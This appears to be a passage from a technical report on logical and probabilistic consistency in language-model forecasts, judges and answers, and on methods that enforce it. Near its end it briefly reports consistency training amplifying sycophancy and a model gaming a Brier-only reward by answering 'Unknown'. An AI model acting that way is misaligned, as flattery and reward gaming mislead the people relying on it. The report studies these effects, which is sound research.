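Each note was the same for all 14 questions, so the model could have changed its whole forecast and stayed coherent. But a number in a note can pull every answer in the same direction. Suppose a model would give 50% to a rise and 50% to no rise, and the remark about 70% moves each answer a fifth of the way toward 70%. Both answers become 54%, so they add up to 108% instead of 100% (own example).

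Relevant information sometimes reduced coherence too. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range improved coherence, but naming the company and adding a news headline reduced it. Instructions to count the past returns in each range and then adjust the resulting shares also reduced it.

Contradictions can also arise between sessions if users add different remarks. Dragonevskiy shows that this can happen even to a model that predicts its training text perfectly. Suppose half the text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author writes 80% of the formal texts, and the second writes 80% of the casual ones. The model then gives the claim a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after a casual one. If these probabilities set the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, a bettor can buy one for 20 cents,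 sell another for 80 cents and keep 60 cents whether the claim is true or false.

The writing style in this example is evidence about the author, so the model's predictions are reasonable as predictions of text. But as Dragonevskiy points out, a user's choice of style is not evidence about the claim. A tester should therefore bet across two contexts only if the difference between them is irrelevant to the answer.

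A coherence test can also cover events years in the future. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about daily returns two, five and ten years after the original dates, and found average profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

### Ten rules and their correlation with accuracy

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that language models systematically violate the rules of probability, in ways that resemble human errors. Paleka and colleagues (ICLR 2025) then asked whether such violations indicate how accurate a forecaster is.

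The study tested models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. Some of the questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the rest from news articles. All the events were decided between May and August 2024, so Brier scores could also be calculated. The table shows how often o1-mini violated each rule, and the correlation between the logarithmic violation score and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

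| Rule | o1-mini violations, forecasting sites | o1-mini violations, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
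| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

For most rules, o1-mini's answers violated the rule in about half of the tuples, even though the model reasons before it answers. Its violation rates were lowest for "consequence" and "and", which only require a probability to stay within a range.

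Paleka and colleagues compared at most 14 forecasters, some of which used the same model with different prompts. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be unlikely to arise by chance (own calculation). Only the "and", "conditional" and "chained conditional" rules exceed this threshold for both sets of questions. For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. The two conditional rules therefore predicted forecasting accuracy better than general ability did, at least among these models.

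One possible explanation is that some rules are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten rules and fails only "but", "conditional" and "chained conditional" (own derivation). The "conditional" rule, for example, would require 50% × 50% to equal 50%. On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini similarly violated these three rules in 75% to 88% of tuples and each of the others in 10% to 43%. Cautious answers near 50% could have helped it only on the other seven rules.

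Extreme answers can hide incoherence as well. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used questions that take two steps to answer. Once a model knows the result of the first step, it should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. When Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking rated its confidence in its own answers, most ratings were close to 100%, and the ratings violated this rule on about 5% of the questions. When the team instead measured confidence by how many of 16 sampled answers agreed, the violation rate was 31%.

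Some evidence also suggests that better forecasting can lead to better coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of past forecasts, then tested it against the same ten rules. The average guaranteed profit fell by 15%, although consistency on negation got worse. The correlation across forecasters still doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate.

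### Newer models and harder questions

Some recent models rarely break the simplest rules. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on mutually exclusive outcomes and on outcomes that imply each other. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A in the English questions. But they reversed the expected order in 29% to 33% of questions in which a probability should rise or fall steadily with a dose.

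Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven newer models the harder task of inferring a hidden fact from a short set of records. For example, a prompt might describe a news source's past reports without saying whether the source is careful. In separate sessions, Potash asked for the probability that a new report is true, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability that the report is true if the source is careful and if it is not. Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to the source being careful, and a probability of 90% to the report being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is not. It should then assign the report a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% (own example).

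GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to this requirement, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent, had an average gap equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. All the models were almost perfectly coherent on synthetic questions that stated every number. The gaps were largest for verbal descriptions of claims that depended on several linked facts.

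Potash also worded some questions three ways to separate random variation from stable contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, while many of Gemini's persisted. Averaging over several wordings would therefore help GLM more than Gemini.

Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this is unavoidable, because a gap means that at least one answer is wrong. When the gaps were large, Gemini's direct answer was usually further from the truth than the probability calculated from its other answers, while for Haiku the calculated probability was worse on average.

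### A forecaster patched to be consistent

If inconsistency goes with inaccuracy, removing the inconsistency might improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, in a version from July 2024. Their patched forecaster answers a question in three steps:

1. It generates related questions, such as the negation.
2. It asks the original model for a probability for each question.
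3. It moves these probabilities to the consistent values from the logarithmic measure, and returns only the one for the original question.

Patching a forecaster doesn't guarantee consistency, because each question leads to a different set of related questions. In an example from the paper, a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The patched forecaster combines each answer with the answer to the next paraphrase, so it still gives about 55% to the original question and 65% to the first paraphrase.

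Applying the patch repeatedly brings such answers closer together, but the cost grows quickly. A patch for all ten rules would need 49 calls to a language model per question, and four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. The team therefore patched only a few rules. The table shows the results for news questions after four rounds:

| | No patch | Negation patch | Paraphrase patch | Expected-evidence patch |
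|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violations | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Paraphrase violations | 27% | 17% | 3% | 18% |
| Expected-evidence violations | 27% | 25% | 28% | 20% |
| And violations | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
| Conditional violations | 88% | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Average profit, all ten rules | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Each patch reduced violations of its own rule, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency with the other rules. The negation patch made the forecasts less accurate and tripled violations of the "and" rule. The expected-evidence patch did better, with a lower average profit on all ten rules and a slightly better Brier score.

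Correcting probabilities to satisfy one rule can make them break another. Suppose a model gives 40% to P, 40% to Q and 30% to "P and Q", which satisfies the "and" rule (own example). It also gives 60% to "not P" and 60% to "not Q", but only 40% to "not (P and Q)". The negation patch leaves P and Q at 40% but raises "P and Q" to about 45%, which breaks the "and" rule because "P and Q" is now more probable than P.

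The results don't contradict a theorem that Dragonevskiy extends from work by Predd and colleagues. Under the theorem, moving an incoherent set of forecasts to the nearest coherent set, as measured by squared distance, improves the set's total Brier score whatever happens, but it can make individual forecasts worse. Suppose a model gives 90% to a claim and 30% to its negation. The nearest coherent pair is 80% and 20%. If the claim is true, the sum of the squared errors falls from 0.10 to 0.08, but the squared error on the claim rises from 0.01 to 0.04 (own example). The patched forecaster returns only one of its adjusted probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that its answers improve.

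Adjusting the numbers also ignores the reasoning behind them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. Moving both forecasts to 45% makes them consistent, but it makes the first forecast worse if 40% was correct. In tests on GPT-5.1's forecasts, moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent values improved the Brier score by 2.8%. A second model, trained to also read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts, improved it by 9.3%.

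## Making inconsistent answers agree

Developers can deal with inconsistency by designing a system that can't contradict itself, correcting a set of answers after the model has given them, or training the model to contradict itself less often. Each approach can make answers agree without making them more accurate.

### Consistency by design

Comparisons can't form a cycle if a judge scores each item separately and a program saves those scores and always prefers the higher one. If draft A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets 6, then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. If the program instead requests new scores before every comparison, random variation between runs can cause cycles.

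Scoring 100 drafts separately takes 100 questions, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. But if the scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, at least 450 of the 4,950 pairs will be tied (own calculation). The judge also never sees two drafts side by side, so it may grade one more strictly than another. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *ELSPR* that pairwise comparison has become the dominant way to use LLM judges because it agrees well with human preferences. A developer who switches to separate scores may therefore lose some accuracy. Comparing all pairs and ranking the drafts by their number of wins also removes cycles, but the ranking contradicts some of the judge's answers.

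For probabilities, the equivalent design is to ask the model only about the most specific outcomes and calculate the rest. Suppose a model gives a home win 50%, a draw 30% and an away win 30%. A program can divide each number by the total of 110%, which gives about 45%, 27% and 27%. It can then add the unrounded values for a home win and a draw to get the probability that the home team avoids defeat, about 73%. Because all the answers come from one distribution, this design prevents every Dutch book, and it still allows any coherent set of answers.

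The main drawback is the number of outcomes, since ten unrelated claims have 1,024 possible combinations of true and false. Putting all the questions in one prompt is easier and made one model's forecasts almost coherent, but it doesn't guarantee coherence. A system that is consistent by design would also pass consistency tests whatever numbers the model gave, so those tests can't be used to find its errors.

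Pres and colleagues are cautious about building such structure into the neural networks themselves. They note that the gains from earlier attempts were often small compared with those from making models larger, and that more general architectures often made these attempts obsolete.

### Choosing the cheapest changes

If a model has already given contradictory answers, a program can look for the cheapest set of changes that removes the contradiction. Suppose a model gives these probabilities (own example):

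| Claim | Probability | Answer | Cost of changing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds | 0.95 | Yes | 2.94 |
| All birds fly | 0.80 | Yes | 1.39 |
| Penguins fly | 0.10 | No | 2.20 |

The three answers can't all be true. The penalty for changing an answer is its *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the opposite answer. For the last claim, this is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. Changing any one answer removes the contradiction, so the program changes the one with the lowest penalty and correctly rejects "all birds fly".

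Log-odds are a natural choice because the consistent set of answers with the lowest total penalty is also the most probable one, if the model's errors on different claims are independent. Rejecting the generalization that birds fly gives a probability of 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 17.1%. Accepting that penguins fly gives 7.6%, and denying that they are birds gives 3.6%.

Now suppose the model gives a higher probability, 0.93, to the claim that all birds fly. Changing that answer would add a penalty of 2.59, so the change with the smallest penalty is now to mark "penguins fly" as true. The program has replaced a correct answer because the model was more confident in a false one.

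Asking the model more questions can help. Suppose it gives the same probabilities for ostriches as for penguins. To keep "all birds fly", the program would have to change two answers, for a total penalty of 4.39. Rejecting the generalization has a penalty of only 2.59, so the program does that instead.

But the same arithmetic can reject a true claim. Suppose a model is 95% confident that lions are mammals. Asked about 20 things that follow from this, it gives 18 correct answers and two wrong ones, each with 90% confidence. Changing the two wrong answers carries a penalty of 4.39, while denying that lions are mammals carries a penalty of only 2.94 and satisfies all 20 implications vacuously (own example).

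Pres and colleagues also describe sampling sets of answers and discarding the sets that break the rule. This can make a false answer more common. If each answer is sampled separately using the original penguin probabilities, 68% of the sets are contradictory. The answer that penguins fly appears in 32% of the remaining sets, up from 10% of all sets (own calculation).

### ConCoRD and its successors

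ConCoRD, a system that Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, introduced, applies this kind of repair to question-answering models. It works in three steps:

1. The model proposes one or more answers to each question, with probabilities.
2. A second model estimates whether any answer implies or contradicts another.
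3. A program called a MaxSAT solver searches for the best combination, given the odds of each answer and the estimated relations.

In one example, a model's top answer to both "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi. The second model detects a contradiction, and the solver changes the first answer to Kabul, the model's second choice.

ConCoRD can also leave a contradiction in place, because breaking a relation only adds a penalty, which is small if the second model has low confidence in the relation. Another setting determines how much weight the original answers get compared with the relations. Each relation connects only two answers, so ConCoRD would have to treat "penguins are birds" as background knowledge to detect the conflict in the penguin example.

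Mitchell and colleagues tested two sizes of the model Macaw on 12,636 facts about 85 subjects, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. They compared ConCoRD with a version that used a fixed list of rules instead of estimated relations. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are true with the share of true claims that the model accepts. They measured consistency as the share of implications that the answers satisfied, counting only those whose premise the model accepted.

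| | Original answers | ConCoRD | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large, accuracy (F1) | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| Macaw-Large, consistency | 83.5% | 92.0% | 93.4% |
| Macaw-3B, accuracy (F1) | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| Macaw-3B, consistency | 87.1% | 94.7% | 93.6% |

For Macaw-Large, the fixed rules made the answers most consistent but raised accuracy only about a third as much as ConCoRD did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that estimating relations and ignoring the uncertain ones may work better than rigidly following a list of them.

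The gains were smaller for questions about images. One model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6%, and another's from 78.4% to 80.4%. Choosing perfectly between each model's top two answers would have raised accuracy to 82.4% and 88.2%, so the solver often missed an available correct answer.

Later systems kept the solver but changed how they collect the claims. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) describes a 2023 system that builds a graph of a model's related claims and then applies a MaxSAT solver to it. The paper also points out that such systems need the solver whenever the model answers, and that it is hard to train a model through a solver.

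### Training on consistent comparisons

A judge can learn inconsistency from its training data, so some methods clean the data first. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, propose REPAIR, which turns contradictory comparisons into a ranking. It ranks each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. It then writes out the comparisons that the ranking implies, including ones missing from the original data.

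One way to measure transitivity is to draw random groups of K items and count the share without a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Larger groups are a stricter test. K items allow 2^(K(K−1)/2) patterns of wins, and only K! of them fit a ranking, so a judge that picks winners at random would score 75% on average with three items but only 12% with five.

The experiment used human comparisons of summaries. Liu and colleagues reversed 10% of the 14,800 comparisons at random to simulate errors, and REPAIR then produced 30,900 consistent ones. In a third version, they added comparisons with the relation negated, for example by asking which summary is worse. They trained a copy of Llama 3 8B on each version and tested all of them on 200 cases:

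| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity, groups of five | Same winner in both orders | Consistent under negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Comparisons with errors | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, plus negated | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on the task produced most of the improvement in transitivity, even when the data contained errors. Repairing the data raised transitivity by another 3.5 points but did not increase agreement with people. The repair also doubled the number of comparisons, so part of the gain may come from more data. Consistency under negation improved only when the training data included negated comparisons.

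The scores for groups of five aren't directly comparable with rates of cyclic triples. A group of five that contains a cycle has one to five cyclic triples out of ten, so a score of 95.4% corresponds to a rate of about 0.5% to 2.3% (own derivation).

Liu and colleagues also used each of five models as the comparator in a sorting program that ranked summaries. Mistral-7B had the second-highest transitivity, 95.1%, but its rankings agreed least with human rankings. It also agreed with people least often in single comparisons, and its consistency did not make up for those mistakes.

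ELSPR removes contradictory judgments instead of replacing them. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare the replies of 14 models to the same instructions, and showed it each pair in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the order changed the winner. Within each group of replies connected by cycles, the method ranks the replies by wins and discards the judgments that disagree with the ranking. About 80% of the data remained.

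Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the data with and without this filtering. Filtering reduced non-transitivity from 64.3% to 50.5% but raised agreement with people by only 0.6 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Max, whose judgments the smaller model had learned from, had a non-transitivity of 68.0%. The non-transitivity figures are high because they count every reply in a cycle, including cycles with ties. If A beats B but both tie with C, all three replies count.

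### Penalizing broken rules

Training can also penalize contradictions directly, and Pres and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A *soft penalty* subtracts points for inconsistent answers from the model's ordinary training score. *Projection* trains the model toward the consistent pattern of answers closest to its current one. In practice, developers often do this by sampling answers, keeping the consistent ones and training on them.

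Calanzone and colleagues use a soft penalty called the *semantic loss*. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy a rule, if each answer is sampled separately. For "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", where the model gives the premise a probability of p₁ and the conclusion p₂, the penalty is

$$L=-\ln\bigl(1-p_1(1-p_2)\bigr).$$

If the model assigns a probability of p₁ = 0.9 to a daffodil being a flower and p₂ = 0.3 to it being mortal, the rule holds with a probability of 37%, and the penalty is about 0.99. Training can reduce the penalty by raising p₂ or lowering p₁.

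If the model is confidently wrong about the conclusion, the penalty mostly lowers its belief in the correct premise. With p₁ = 0.9 for the premise and p₂ = 0.02 for the conclusion, a small training step lowers the log-odds of the premise five times as much as it raises those of the conclusion, assuming that the two can change independently (own calculation). Calanzone and colleagues can prevent this by adding known facts. If a database lists the daffodil as a flower, the penalty becomes −ln(p₁p₂), and training on it raises the probability of both claims.

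They trained Llama 2 models on facts and rules of this kind. These models did better than systems that relied on external solvers. With few training facts, they were also more accurate and consistent than models that had learned the facts in the usual way.

An earlier version, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), tested Macaw-Large on subjects that were not in its training data. Accuracy and consistency improved, and both were higher than with a variant of ConCoRD. The advantage over ordinary training was clearest when the model was trained on only 5% to 10% of the facts. With 75% of the facts, the two methods gave comparable results on conclusions but not on premises.

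The benefit also depends on how inconsistent a model is to begin with. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) applied the same penalty to neural networks for tasks such as sudoku. Average F1 scores rose by at most 0.02, but sudoku scores rose by 0.11 to 0.15. Without the penalty, consistency was only 11% for the sudoku network but already above 98% for several simpler tasks.

When the answers are probabilities, Andrews proposes training the model with a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against them, alongside other training signals. A second model could search for new questions on which the first is still incoherent.

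### Training on outcomes

Training a language model to forecast better can also make its forecasts more consistent with each other. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and about 52,000 questions that language models had written from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They rewarded correct answers and well-chosen probabilities, but not agreement between answers.

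The trained model's forecasts were more accurate and better calibrated. The 15% drop in the average guaranteed profit came from tests on events up to 2028. (The paper's main text says 44%, but its detailed results give 15%.) The change varied widely between rules:

| Rule | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
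| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Chained conditional | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |

Consistency improved relatively little on the two conditional rules, which had the strongest correlations with accuracy in the tests by Paleka and colleagues. A second measure of inconsistency fell by only 4% on average.

### Degenerate answers and gains that don't transfer

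A consistency penalty can reward useless answers. A forecaster that gives every event a probability of 50% passes seven of the ten forecasting rules. A full coherence test would catch this forecaster, but not one that always gives the most specific outcomes equal probabilities, whatever the evidence. A judge that always prefers the draft whose title comes first in the alphabet never produces a cycle of preferences (own examples). Pres and colleagues suggest combining consistency with an ordinary training objective, and also limiting how far training can move a model from its original behavior.

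Chandak and colleagues observed a similar problem with a reward based only on the Brier score. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right, giving it with 5% confidence scores on average only 0.0025 points more than giving no forecast, so the reward barely encouraged guessing. Adding a point for each correct answer raises this advantage to 0.0525 points (own calculation). With this combined reward, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

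Training can also remove a contradiction by changing the wrong side. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains models to behave in line with their stated rules. If a model's stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but it complies, training may make it consistent either by teaching it to refuse, which makes it stricter, or by relaxing the rule to permit the request.

Consistency training is riskiest when nobody specifies the right answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that reward similar outputs for related inputs without labeling any output as correct. Pres and colleagues cite it as evidence that such training can amplify sycophancy in models built for controlled experiments.

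Pres and colleagues hope that training on some consistency rules will teach models to respect others, much as training on some instructions teaches them to follow new ones. Results so far give this hope limited support. Repaired comparisons did not improve consistency under negation, and the patched forecaster improved reliably only on the rule it enforced. Developers can test for broader gains by leaving some rules out of training, then measuring violations of those rules and accuracy on questions with known answers.

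## Using the checks as a specification when no answer can be verified

An ordinary test compares a system's answers with a specification of what the system must do. When nobody knows the right answers, a tester can still check whether the system's answers follow the consistency rules. Fluri and colleagues proposed this approach for models that exceed human ability and tried it in chess, forecasting and law.

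### Chess, forecasts and legal decisions

In chess, they made four kinds of changes to a position that shouldn't affect the expected result. They then counted how often the score from Leela Chess Zero, which runs from −1 to 1, changed anyway:

| Change to the position | Positions | Score changed by more than 0.1 | Score changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
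| Play the move that the engine recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move was a blunder. When the engine searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

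Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 against four rules. The table shows the share of strong violations (above 0.2). The values of k were derived for this report.

| Rule | k | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady change over time, as with sports records | 2 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 4 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

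Bayes' rule requires P(A | B) × P(B) to equal P(B | A) × P(A), because both products are the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose a model gives A and B a probability of 50% each, A given B 60%, and B given A 40% (own example). The products are 30% and 20%, so the four answers are inconsistent. Any three of them are consistent, because some value for the fourth would make the products equal.

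GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule than on the other three checks, so Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing failures as models get better. But the 58.8% for Bayes' rule isn't directly comparable with the 10.9% for negation. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of four percentage points counts as strong, while negation requires 20 points (own calculation).

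For legal decisions, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then changed each suspect's criminal record in ten ways. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail but granted it when the record was worse. A second test used a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. Two answers are enough to show either kind of failure, so Bayes' rule is the only check in the study that needs more than two.

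### Where the need is real

Long-range forecasts need such checks most. In 2026, the best forecasting systems come close to professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months, so human judgment is no longer a good standard for grading them, and the outcomes of their forecasts for 2035 won't be known for years.

Testing a system on past events only partly solves this problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that the outcomes may be in the system's training data, and that some questions, such as those about pandemics before 2020, have no suitable precedents. They therefore also published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028.

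Mathematical proofs written in a formal language don't need consistency checks. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step, so it rejects a wrong proof even if no person could have found the mistake. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask.

Chess falls between these cases. The results of many games show how strong an engine is overall, but not whether its score for a particular position is right.

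### Every consistent set of answers passes

If the true answers obey the rules, a system must be consistent to be right about everything. Consistency isn't sufficient, though, because a complete set of answers can obey the rules even when some of the answers are false.

Ten drafts can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and every one passes a transitivity test, even if only one is correct. The reverse of the correct ranking also passes, although every comparison in it is wrong.

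Adding more logical rules doesn't solve this. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no claims have 1,048,576 possible combinations of true and false. For each combination, there could be a model whose answers all fit it, including those about negations, conjunctions and implications. All these models would pass every logical test, but only one would be right about all 20 claims (own derivation).

Andrews uses *representation theorems* to describe precisely what passing the strictest possible test shows about a model. These theorems state that behavior satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective could explain it. De Finetti's theorem about Dutch books is one example.

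A second example, Afriat's theorem, concerns purchases. Suppose an assistant has $10 to spend on apples and bread (own example). When an apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When the prices are swapped, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, it spends $10 when the other basket would have cost only $8. The first purchase therefore implies that it prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite.

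According to the theorem, if a set of purchases contains no such contradiction, some utility function explains all of them. These contradictions can be cycles of three or more baskets. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in a 2023 study, on an index where 1 normally means no contradictions and the example above scores 0.8 (own calculation). But the study used only two goods and few budgets, so the model had limited opportunity to contradict itself.

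A third theorem covers beliefs and preferences together, based on how someone divides money among bets on different events. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to language models.

As with the Dutch book test, passing means that the model's collected answers fully satisfy the chosen standard of rationality, but new questions could still reveal a violation.

A model can also pass these tests with unfounded beliefs or the wrong aims. A model that gives a 98% chance to an away win and 1% each to a home win and a draw is coherent, even if it knows nothing about the teams. An assistant that always spends its whole budget on bread passes Afriat's test, even if its user asked for apples (own examples). Andrews therefore sees the tests as a complement to other methods. One such method checks whether events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, which requires actual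 outcomes.

The choice of axioms matters too. The standard theory of rational choice rules out preferring known risks to unknown ones, but some people may want a system to have that preference when it faces real uncertainty. Such a system would fail the third test without having made a mistake.

### What a violation rate reveals about errors

Under some assumptions, a tester can estimate the error rate from the share of cyclic triples. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and each comparison is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. There are two ways to get a cycle:

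- Only the comparison of A with C is wrong. The probability of this is e(1 − e)².
- Only the comparison of A with C is right. The probability of this is e²(1 − e).

The sum is

$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e).$$

In the tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 8.5% of instructions when all three competitors were close in quality. Solving e(1 − e) = 0.085 gives two possible error rates, about 9% and about 91%, because reversing every answer reverses the direction of each cycle without changing the number of cycles. The tester needs other evidence to tell which rate is right.

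Even with independent errors, most mistakes don't produce a cycle. At an error rate of 9%, about a quarter of triples contain at least one wrong answer, but only a third of those are cyclic. For example, if the correct order is A, B, C and the only mistake is to rank B above A, the answers still fit the order B, A, C.

The estimate can be far off if the errors aren't independent or equally likely. The table shows some cases (own calculations):

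| Judge | Cyclic triples | Wrong comparisons | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random in 9.4% of comparisons | 8.5% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Errs in 20% of close comparisons and 2% of the others | 5.2% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Always prefers the longer answer, which is worse in 40% of pairs | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Always prefers the worse answer | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second row assumes that each triple has two close pairs and one pair that is further apart. In the third row, the judge never produces a cycle, no matter how often the longer answer is worse, because lengths always form a ranking.

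Some evidence suggests that errors that don't create cycles are common. In the study of long answers by Jahan and colleagues, GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of testable triples, which would suggest an error rate of at most about 5%. But it disagreed with human preferences in almost a third of comparisons. That gap is large, even though not all of these disagreements were errors, since people also disagree with each other.

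If a true ranking exists, the cycle rate sets bounds on the error rate, however the errors occur. Every cyclic triple contains at least one wrong answer. If a share r of all triples is cyclic, the average number of wrong answers per triple is therefore at least r, so at least r/3 of the comparisons are wrong. Every cyclic triple also contains at least one right answer, so at most 1 − r/3 are wrong (own derivation). A cycle rate of 8.5% thus proves only that the error rate is between 2.8% and 97.2%.

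### Searching for truth inside the model

Some researchers have used consistency to find out what a model knows, instead of only testing what it answers. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which works on a model's *activations*, the numbers its neural network calculates while processing a text. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and shows why it can fail.

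The method gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as in "Are cats mammals? Yes". It then trains a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1. Ideally, this number is the probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the number for "Yes" and p⁻ the number for "No", training minimizes the average of

$$\bigl(p^{+}-(1-p^{-})\bigr)^2+\min(p^{+},p^{-})^2.$$

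The first term is the negation rule, which requires the two numbers to add up to 1. The second term penalizes a probe that avoids contradictions by always giving 50%. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Training uses no correct answers, but the probe only sorts the questions into two groups and doesn't show which group has "yes" as the true answer. In the experiments, researchers determined which group it was by comparing the groups with known answers.

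Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For instance, a probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if the number is odd (own example). The two values always add up to 1, and one of them is 0, so both terms are zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

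In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With the language model Chinchilla, many of the probes identified the added word perfectly, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes mostly predicted her opinion instead of the review's. They note that the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt.

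A standard statistical method that ignores the negation rule made predictions similar to those of contrast-consistent search. This suggests that the rule contributed little and that both methods found whichever feature was most prominent in the activations.

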